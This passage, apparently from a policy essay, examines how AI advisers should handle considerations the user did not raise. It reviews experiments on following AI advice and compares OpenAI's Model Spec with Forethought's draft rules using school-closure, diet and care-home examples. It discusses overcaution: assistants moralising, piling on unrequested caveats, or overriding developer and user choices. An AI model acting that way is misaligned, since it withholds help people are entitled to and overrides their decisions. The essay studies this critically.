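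The effect depended on how people rated their own financial skill. The 115 most confident people switched to the recommended option 53% of the time if the AI had sometimes stayed silent, and 38% if it had always advised. Among everyone else, the figures were 68% and 73%, a difference that could be due to chance. People's actual accuracy did not explain the pattern. Confident people who always received advice followed it less as the experiment went on, so they seem to have grown tired of it. Those whose AI sometimes stayed silent showed no such decline and reported less mental effort.

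Following advice more often improves decisions only if the advice is good, as it always was in this experiment. An exploratory analysis suggests that the adviser's silences also helped confident people more than others to reach a good final answer. If ministers are like the confident participants, an adviser who recommends something on every question may find them less willing to listen when a recommendation matters. But silence meant no help at all, so the experiment by Wolczynski and colleagues doesn't show how people would respond to an adviser who sometimes recommends and otherwise sets out the trade-offs.

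### Adding reasons to a recommendation

In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran a pension experiment with a real trade-off between risk and return. They asked 400 South Korean employees to divide a hypothetical pension balance among 11 products, using a table of past returns and risks. Each person then saw one of two AI-generated portfolios and could revise their own. GPT-4 Turbo's portfolio was aggressive and GPT-4o's was cautious, although both models had received the same table. Half of the participants also read a short rationale.

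About 81% of people revised their portfolios, and nearly all who did moved towards the recommendation, on average by about half of the suggested change. Overall, 37% of the difference between the two recommendations appeared in people's final choices. The figure was 41% with a rationale and 32% without one. This gap could be due to chance, though the experiment could also have missed a moderate effect.

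The researchers judged portfolios by their Sharpe ratio, which is the return above that of a safe product, divided by volatility. They did not treat any one portfolio as correct, since a cautious person can reasonably accept a lower return. The average ratio rose slightly after people saw a recommendation, but this gain disappears if the products' returns have even a modest positive correlation. The aggressive and cautious recommendations led people to take clearly different amounts of risk, with no detectable difference in the ratio. For people who already had a table of options, a recommendation did little to make their choices more efficient, but it did change how much risk they took, depending on which model had advised them.

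Participants also misjudged how their first portfolio compared with the recommendation. About 27% thought theirs had both a higher return and a lower risk, but this was true for only 3%. An adviser could correct the mistake by showing the risk and return of both portfolios side by side.

### What people say they want

*What types of advice do decision-makers prefer?* (Dalal and Bonaccio, 2010) compared five kinds of help: a recommendation for an option, a recommendation against one, information about the options, advice on how to decide, and sympathy. *How to give advice* (Jarrett, 2010) describes the two studies. In one, hundreds of students imagined decisions such as which job to apply for, and said how satisfied they would be with each kind of help from a friend. They liked all five but consistently preferred information. In the other, different students imagined asking an expert where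 to open a shop, how to lay off staff or how to invest an inheritance. They also liked information best, but welcomed a recommendation, especially about the inheritance.

These answers support giving the options first and a recommendation on request as a way to satisfy people, but they don't show that people decide better when they receive the advice they prefer. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) had 243 people play a bargaining game in groups of three. Players traded coloured chips, and the researchers assigned each player private values for them. In different rounds, an AI system suggested trades, commented on the player's own proposals, or traded on the player's behalf. The largest share of players, 44%, preferred having the AI suggest trades, while 19% preferred to let it trade for them. Yet groups gained significantly more only when players could hand over the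 trading. When the AI suggested trades, players often changed or ignored suggestions that would have created more value than their own proposals.

The sepsis physicians improved on weak advice, whereas these players were given strong advice and made it worse by changing it. Whether people benefit from adjusting a recommendation may depend mostly on whether they or the adviser know more, so an adviser has reason to say how reliable its recommendation is in the case at hand. The players would have done best to let the adviser decide, but a minister can't do that, because the minister answers for the decision.

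People may also care about an adviser's reasons. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) used a questionnaire to measure the values of 121 people in the US and UK, then showed them eight everyday dilemmas with replies from three AI advisers. Suppose someone who puts family first is offered a promotion that would mean less time with their children. Their values seem to favour declining. One adviser recommends declining because children need their parents. Another recommends declining because it would leave the person free for a bigger offer later. The third recommends accepting because the extra money would help the family.

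When people chose which adviser they would ask, 40% of choices went to the one that argued from their values against the decision they were expected to make. The adviser that matched both their values and the expected decision got 31%, and the one that matched only the decision got 29%. Park and colleagues suggest that people want to hear alternatives that start from what they care about. A minister who puts saving lives first might therefore be willing to hear that keeping schools open would protect grandparents who would otherwise look after the children.

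People may instead have chosen mainly by the decision and cared little about the reasons. Two of the three advisers recommended the expected decision, so they split its supporters, and together they received 60% of the choices. The researchers also inferred each person's preferred decision from the questionnaire, so some participants may have favoured the other option. The preference for the third adviser faded when people chose advisers for new tasks without seeing the replies. In those choices, people declined any adviser 12% of the time when the task was to consult one, and 38% of the time when the adviser would act on their behalf.

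### Judging a choice that has no correct answer

Most of these experiments compared people's choices with a correct answer. The word puzzles and financial decisions had one built in, and five specialists supplied it in the sepsis experiment, though they had to discuss 28 of the 88 treatment ratings because their first scores were too far apart. The choice between A, B and D has no such answer, because no panel could rate B as optimal without deciding how much a death counts against a day of school. Doctors' results with a recommendation are therefore weak evidence of whether ministers would make better trade-offs with one.

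Even without a list of correct choices, researchers can judge decisions by their consistency. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) proposes stating a standard of good decision-making, then testing whether choices respond to probabilities, values and trade-offs as that standard requires. The result depends on the chosen standard and on the statistical model used to apply it.

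The least demanding standard is that nobody should choose a dominated option. A form of advice that led more people to choose C, the dominated option, would be worse, whatever their values. But we can't use this standard to judge whether someone should have chosen A, B or D.

A more informative test compares people's choices with weights they stated beforehand. Under the weights used to illustrate the fourth view, B scored 72, A 60 and D 40, so a minister with those weights would fall 12 points short of the best option by choosing A and 32 short by choosing D. Researchers could ask many people for their weights, randomly give them either a table of options or the same table with a recommendation, and compare the average shortfall in each group. This would show which form of advice better helped people act on their own priorities.

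Parts of this method already exist. In *Conceptual and Methodological Issues in Evaluating Multidimensional Visualizations for Decision Support*, Dimara, Bezerianos and Dragicevic asked people to choose holiday packages using different kinds of charts and tables, then checked whether each choice was consistent with the person's own preferences. The closest evidence on serious decisions comes from patient decision aids, which explain the available treatments and help patients work out what matters to them. According to *Establishing the effectiveness of patient decision aids*, only 13 of 86 studies reported whether the resulting choices matched the patients' values.

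The studies that did are fairly encouraging for the fourth view. *Clarifying Values*, a review that combined the results of many trials, found that exercises in which patients state their values improve the match between those values and their choices. Methods that draw on multi-criteria decision analysis seemed to work especially well. But the review warns that this result may be partly circular. If an aid shows patients which treatment ranks first by their stated weights, many will choose that treatment, and their choices will then score as a good match on a measure that uses the same weights.

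Choices that better match patients' values don't always come with other signs of a better decision, such as less conflict or regret. *Effectiveness of an Intervention Supporting Shared Decision Making for Destination Therapy* reports a trial at six hospitals of decision aids for people considering a permanent heart pump. With the aids, choices matched patients' values more closely, but patients felt no less conflict or regret. Measures of this match can also be crude. *Use of Adaptive Conjoint Analysis–Based Values Clarification in a Patient Decision Aid* describes a trial about surgery and radiotherapy in which, for some groups, the researchers inferred the expected choice from the single feature a patient ranked highest, or second highest if the first was a high chance of survival. They devised this measure after collecting the data.

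None of these researchers tested whether people's choices better match their previously stated weights when they are given a recommendation or a list of options. Anyone running such a test would have to allow for errors in the stated weights. One way is to use decisions where small errors don't matter, such as the worked example, in which B is the best option for a wide range of weights on deaths. To avoid circularity, they could measure the weights some weeks earlier and by a different method, such as the choices between whole policies in the Dutch surveys.

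A harder problem is that good advice can change how much weight a person gives each objective. A minister who learns what months without school do to young children may rightly give schooling more weight. The minister's new choice would look like a mistake if researchers judged it by the earlier weights. They could also ask for the weights again after the advice, but a persuasive adviser may have influenced the new answers. There is therefore stronger evidence that a form of advice helped if people's choices fit both their earlier and later weights.

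This problem is especially serious for outside objectives, because an adviser mentions them partly in case the decider hasn't thought of them. If researchers ask a health official beforehand only about deaths and hospital beds, they won't know how much the official values schooling when they judge the official's choice. They would need to ask about schooling, income and liberty too. But asking might remind the official of those goals, so researchers should ask well before the experiment and include some questions about unrelated subjects.

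## What developers tell assistants to do about goals the user did not mention

Researchers haven't settled which form of advice leads to better decisions, but companies that build assistants still have to choose one. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants ChatGPT and its other models to behave, with examples of good and bad replies. Several of its rules apply to goals the user didn't mention, and these rules reflect different views of an adviser's job.

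The rules discussed here come from the 27 October 2025 version of the document, which OpenAI updated on 18 December 2025 and 18 August 2026. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the updates mainly added guidance about teenagers, clarified how assistants should treat false premises, and introduced a section on being clear about capabilities and limits. They also made small changes that the notes don't list, so the wording of some rules may now differ. OpenAI also acknowledges that its models do not yet fully behave as the document describes.

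### The user's own unmentioned goals

OpenAI compares a good assistant to a conscientious employee, who looks beyond the literal wording of a request to what the person wants to achieve. If a request seems to conflict with the user's long-term goals, the assistant should briefly point this out and then respect the user's decision. In one example, a user is tired of missing out on promotions and asks for a resignation letter, planning to quit the next day. The assistant recalls that the user is saving for a home and wants a stable income, so before drafting anything, it warns that quitting without another job could delay the purchase and suggests other steps.

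This resembles the fourth view, because the assistant applies priorities that the user stated earlier. It also has that view's Anchoring Problem, since the user may now care more about leaving than about the house. And a user who has already thought about the money has to say so before getting the letter. The assistant could have written the letter and put the warning above it.

When an assistant doesn't know the user's priorities, OpenAI tells it to weigh the harm a wrong assumption could do against the inconvenience of asking. Usually the assistant should attempt the task and state what it has assumed. Unless evidence suggests otherwise, it should also assume that the user has a weak preference for kindness, truth and the flourishing of humanity. That assumption could justify mentioning schools to a health official who asked only about infections, because most officials would presumably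 rather not harm pupils needlessly. But OpenAI says such assumptions must never override instructions. It also forbids assistants to adopt goals of their own, such as enforcing morality.

### Harm to other people, without a lecture

OpenAI's rule against lying includes the instruction that applies most directly to outside objectives. By default, an assistant should tell the user about possible side effects of its advice, particularly those the request doesn't clearly imply. If there are many, it should summarise the main ones first and offer the rest on request. An assistant that recommends closing schools to reduce infections would therefore have to mention the lost lessons. This is close to the third view, since the assistant discloses the effect but doesn't have to decide how much it matters.

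It is less clear how far this duty extends to effects on third parties. The rule's examples involve secrets, invented facts and white lies, and none involves advice that harms someone outside the conversation. Elsewhere, OpenAI discourages moral comment. When a user asks for a tobacco company business plan, the assistant should write it, and OpenAI rejects a reply that opens with ethical questions. When a user asks whether to adopt a dog or buy one from a breeder, the assistant should describe the advantages of each. OpenAI criticises a reply that favours adoption on ethical, environmental and social grounds, because its moralising tone might alienate people with good reasons to choose a breeder.

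These rules are easier to reconcile if the point of mentioning a side effect is to tell the user something new. Anyone who starts a tobacco company knows that smoking kills, but a health official may not know that closing schools can expose grandparents to the infection. So the assistant could tell the tobacco entrepreneur that small children can poison themselves with nicotine pouches, which is less widely known and matters for the packaging. OpenAI doesn't state this test, but it fits the examples.

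On disputed moral questions, OpenAI's default is the third view. The assistant should generally explain the context and the strongest arguments on each side without taking a side. OpenAI makes exceptions for serious violations of human rights, such as slavery, and for questions with no valid opposing view. In one example, the question is whether it would be acceptable to misgender someone to prevent a nuclear war, and the right answer is "Yes". Supporters of the third view can make the same exception for options like E, which hardly anyone's values would favour. The exceptions don't cover the choice between strict closure (A) and partial closure (B), so an assistant that followed this default would explain the trade-off without recommending either.

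OpenAI also wants assistants to give information on medical, legal and financial matters but leave definitive advice to licensed professionals. In its example reply to a user who asks whether to buy shares in a company, the assistant offers to give arguments for and against. But the assistant also says that broad index funds suit most people better than individual shares, which is effectively a recommendation.

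### Assistants limited to one task

Many people use an assistant inside another company's product. OpenAI calls these companies developers and gives them wide freedom to restrict what the assistant does. In its examples, the assistant in a recipe app declines to discuss sports news, and a shop's assistant follows an instruction not to mention other shops' products. This is the first view, except that a business has chosen the adviser's domain objective.

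A business can change some of the rules more easily than others.

| Rule in the October 2025 version | Who can change it | Closest view |
|---|---|---|
| Keep to the task the developer has set | The developer | First |
| Point out conflicts with the user's long-term goals | The developer or user, even by implication | Fourth |
| Take no side on disputed moral questions | The developer or user, but only explicitly | Third |
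| Disclose side effects of advice | The developer or user, but only explicitly | Third |
| Leave definitive medical, legal and financial advice to professionals | The developer, but only explicitly | Third |

On one reading of the fourth row, a specialised assistant can decline questions outside its role but should still disclose any effects of its advice that fall outside that role. Suppose a health ministry sets up an assistant that answers only questions about infection control. It can decline an official's request to redesign the exam timetable. But if it recommends closing schools, it should mention the lost lessons, because they are a side effect of its own advice. OpenAI gives no example that confirms this reading, though it does state that developers cannot cancel the rule by implication.

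A developer could still explicitly tell the assistant to leave out side effects. OpenAI defends its general tolerance of restrictions by arguing that businesses with overly restrictive rules will lose customers to rivals. This is plausible for a recipe app that won't discuss sport, because users can see the restriction. It is much less plausible when users can't tell what the assistant has omitted, or when the people harmed aren't customers and so can't switch to a rival, as with pupils affected by an epidemic adviser's recommendations.

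As a partial safeguard, OpenAI says an assistant should not quietly follow a developer's instruction if that would mislead the user. This doesn't apply if the developer has marked the instruction as confidential. For example, if a developer allows only metric units and a user asks for the distance to the sun in miles, the assistant should explain that it can't answer in miles and give the distance in kilometres. An infection-control assistant could likewise explain that it can't assess the effect on education and that someone else should.

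### Forethought's proposal

In its Model Spec, OpenAI mostly tells assistants to serve the user's goals and disclose what their advice would do. Forethought wants assistants to sometimes raise what would be good for society as well. Its exploratory note of 17 April 2026 contains draft rules that a developer could add to the Model Spec or a similar document, such as Anthropic's constitution for its assistant, Claude. Under these rules, an assistant would question how a user is approaching an unusually important decision and openly mention a public consideration the user had neglected.

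The legislative aide example illustrates the second behaviour. The assistant names the bills most likely to pass and to be popular in the senator's state, then says it will "flag separately" the pandemic preparedness bill. It says the bill is "not a political winner", but notes that there has been little progress on the subject since COVID-19. It adds that it doesn't know whether this changes anything for the senator, then returns to the original question and offers more detail on any of the bills.

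The aide therefore gets a complete answer based on the senator's criteria, as under the fourth view. The added remark reflects the assistant's judgement of what is good for society, as under the second view, but that judgement doesn't change the recommendation. The separate label is essential because the assistant would have misled the aide, even if for a good cause, had it put the pandemic bill in its top three and claimed that voters would like it.

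OpenAI's rules would probably permit this remark but not require it. Choosing two other bills doesn't cause a pandemic, so neglecting this bill misses a benefit but isn't obviously a side effect of the advice. To justify the remark, the assistant would have to rely on its assumption that users have a weak preference for human flourishing. Forethought's draft tells the assistant that it has its own view of what is good for society and may raise a consideration on that basis. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's ban on pursuing additional goals, although both documents forbid the assistant to push the user towards a decision.

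A sceptic could also ask why the assistant should single out this bill. The aide's file contains about a dozen bills, and someone else might have chosen one on rural hospitals or deaths in childbirth. If all 100 Senate offices used the same assistant, they could all receive the same remark. The assistant could partly answer this objection by offering to rank every bill in the file by how many deaths it might prevent, whatever its political prospects. The pandemic bill might still come first, but the aide could then dispute the estimate or the criterion.

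Another of Forethought's examples comes closer to the second view. An OpenAI executive has to divide computing power among several teams and eventually asks the assistant what to decide. In the model answer, the assistant leans towards a meaningful increase for the team that works on keeping AI systems aligned with human intentions. It discloses that this is partly because the research could benefit society, and not only because of the company's near-term priorities. When the executive dismisses the argument and asks for help justifying a minimal allocation, the assistant states its disagreement and then provides a reasonable and honest justification. The assistant thus considers the public interest in its recommendation, but it makes one only after the executive asks, and the executive still decides.

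### An informal test of three assistants

Forethought gave ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini four scenarios and compared their answers with those the author had hoped for. The assistants did less than the author wanted to question the user's approach and raise public considerations. In one scenario, the head of an AI company asks whether to pause development after worrying safety tests. The assistants mostly gave detailed strategic analysis and rarely suggested that the decision needed a better process or that the user might be biased.

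In the legislative example, a couple of the assistants mentioned the effect of the pandemic bill, but the author complained that they did so only in passing. This scenario is the closest to the question of outside objectives, and the problem in it was more that the assistants gave the effect too little prominence than that they omitted it.

The test is also very small. One person invented the scenarios, wrote the ideal answers and judged the results, all in a couple of days. Two of the four scenarios involve executives at AI companies, whose decisions aren't typical. The comparison doesn't show how often assistants omit important effects in everyday requests, or whether users would have welcomed the additions. Developers have also released new models since April.

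A more systematic test would need one set of requests where the obvious advice would have a serious effect on third parties that the user hadn't mentioned, and another set where it wouldn't. Researchers could count how often an assistant mentions the effect in the first set and how often it adds a needless warning in the second. Without the second set, an assistant that warned about every possible effect would get a perfect score. People with different political views should decide in advance which effects deserve a mention, because otherwise the test will only measure whether an assistant agrees with its designers.

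Some requests should also differ only in what the user already knows. One official might ask for a plan to reduce infections, and another might ask for the same plan but add that the education ministry is assessing school closures. A good assistant would mention schools more briefly to the second official. A test that only counted mentions would wrongly mark this as a failure.

### How high to set the bar

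Forethought wants the bar for raising an unrequested consideration to depend on the stakes and on how receptive the user is likely to be. A rough calculation shows why there has to be a bar. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the user hasn't thought of a consideration and, if they haven't, a 1% chance that hearing about it would change their decision. If the user's time is worth £36 an hour, the ten seconds it takes to read a sentence about it are worth 10p. The sentence is worth including if changing the decision would bring a benefit of more than £20, because 0.5 × 0.01 × £20 is 10p.

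Reading time is probably the smallest drawback of adding caveats, and an assistant that considered only reading time would mention almost everything. A user who gets six caveats with every answer will stop reading them and may miss the one that matters. An assistant therefore has to compare each addition with the more important ones it might crowd out, as well as with saying nothing. OpenAI's instruction to summarise the main side effects first and offer the rest on request is a sensible way to do this.

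OpenAI also gives an example about timing, in which a user leaves a pan unattended during a video call. The assistant should say nothing until black smoke starts to rise from the pan. Waiting is reasonable here because the assistant can still speak up once it sees smoke. An assistant advising on school closures may not get a second chance, because the official might read only one answer and the harm might not appear until pupils sit their exams. An assistant should therefore be more willing to speak up when a decision is hard to reverse or its harm is slow to appear, even if the stakes are the same.

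Receptiveness is a more doubtful criterion. If the consequences fall on the user, not raising them with someone who doesn't want to hear about them respects that person's choice. If they fall on other people, the criterion can lead the assistant to say least to the users who most need to hear about them. An official who is impatient with talk about schools would hear less about the effects on pupils than one who already cared about pupils. Forethought suggests asking whether the user would be grateful, now or in hindsight, for having their approach questioned, but that test doesn't consider whether the pupils would be grateful.

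Forethought partly allows for this. It also asks whether a person of integrity would feel obliged to mention the point, and wants assistants to disagree more readily when the stakes are high. OpenAI's default on side effects has no exception for unreceptive users. A reasonable compromise would be to let receptiveness affect how the assistant raises serious harm to others, but not whether it does. One plain sentence is enough for an impatient official. An assistant that guesses what users want to hear might also stay silent too often, given how readily ChatGPT affirmed people's plans in the charitable donation experiment.

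The objection that an assistant may push an agenda also applies when it stays silent, because omitting a consideration can change a decision just as mentioning one can. OpenAI lists both selective emphasis and the omission of viewpoints among the ways an assistant could steer a user. But when an assistant raises a consideration the user did not mention, its developer has influenced what counts as important, and with OpenAI's models that influence can reach hundreds of millions of people.

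OpenAI writes in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that it wants AI that more people can "access, understand, and help shape". Publishing the rules helps, because critics can object to a particular example. But readers can't tell from the rules which considerations a model will raise in practice, since these also depend on values it learned in training.

Additions are easier to defend when they describe the effects of an action the assistant recommended. Those effects are relevant to any user, and most people agree that injuries and lost schooling matter. Mentioning a cause that the user could support, but that the advice doesn't affect, is harder to defend because it is further from the request and more likely to reflect the developer's priorities. The pandemic bill is somewhere in between, because the aide did ask which bills to prioritise.

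### Three requests

A health official asks for a plan to minimise deaths this winter. The assistant can provide the plan for strict closure from the worked example, and then add:

> This plan has the fewest deaths, about 2,000, but closes schools for all 40 school days and loses £9bn of output. Keeping schools mostly open would lead to about 2,000 more deaths, but save £4bn of output and 30 days of school per pupil. Is anyone else advising the minister on schools and the economy?

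By giving the figures, the assistant follows OpenAI's default on side effects without judging how many lost lessons a life is worth. Its closing question follows Forethought's advice to check whether the process suits the decision. If the official replies that the education ministry is preparing its own estimates, the assistant can return to infections, as the argument about double counting supports. It should still keep one line about schools in the written plan, because the minister may read the plan without the conversation.

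A patient with high blood pressure asks for a diet that will lower it. Most of the consequences fall on the patient, so the patient's priorities should decide nearly everything. Under OpenAI's rules, the assistant would give general information and suggest checking with a doctor. It should ask about kidney disease and current medicines before suggesting a salt substitute, because many contain potassium, which can be dangerous for some patients. It can state assumptions about cost and family meals, such as that the patient has an ordinary food budget and cooks for other people.

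The diet may also reduce greenhouse gas emissions, as eating less meat usually does. But one person's meals make very little difference, and many people would feel lectured if the assistant mentioned this. OpenAI would probably treat the point like the environmental argument for adopting a dog, and Forethought's bar is also a reason to leave it out unless the patient has shown an interest. A short note on emissions would be easier to justify if a hospital group asked for menus for thousands of patients, because the effect would be larger.

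A care home manager asks how to save £200,000 a year, and the assistant suggests, among other things, cutting the night shift from three carers to two. Beside that suggestion, the assistant should mention that a resident who falls at night could wait longer for help while both carers are busy elsewhere. This is a serious side effect of its own suggestion, the manager may not have considered it, and the residents aren't there to raise it. The assistant should also point to savings that don't affect night care, such as renegotiating supplier contracts. An opening paragraph on the ethics of redundancy would add nothing, because the manager already knows that someone will lose a job.

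If the manager has considered the risk and still wants the smaller shift, the assistant should help, perhaps by planning how the two carers will cover the building. It should not help if the plan would break a legal staffing minimum, because OpenAI forbids its models to facilitate illegal conduct. The case is hardest when the company that owns the home built the assistant and ordered it never to discuss residents' safety. OpenAI lets developers switch off the default on side effects, but also tells its models to avoid causing direct physical harm. Neither rule specifies how likely a fall has to be before the assistant must speak up anyway.
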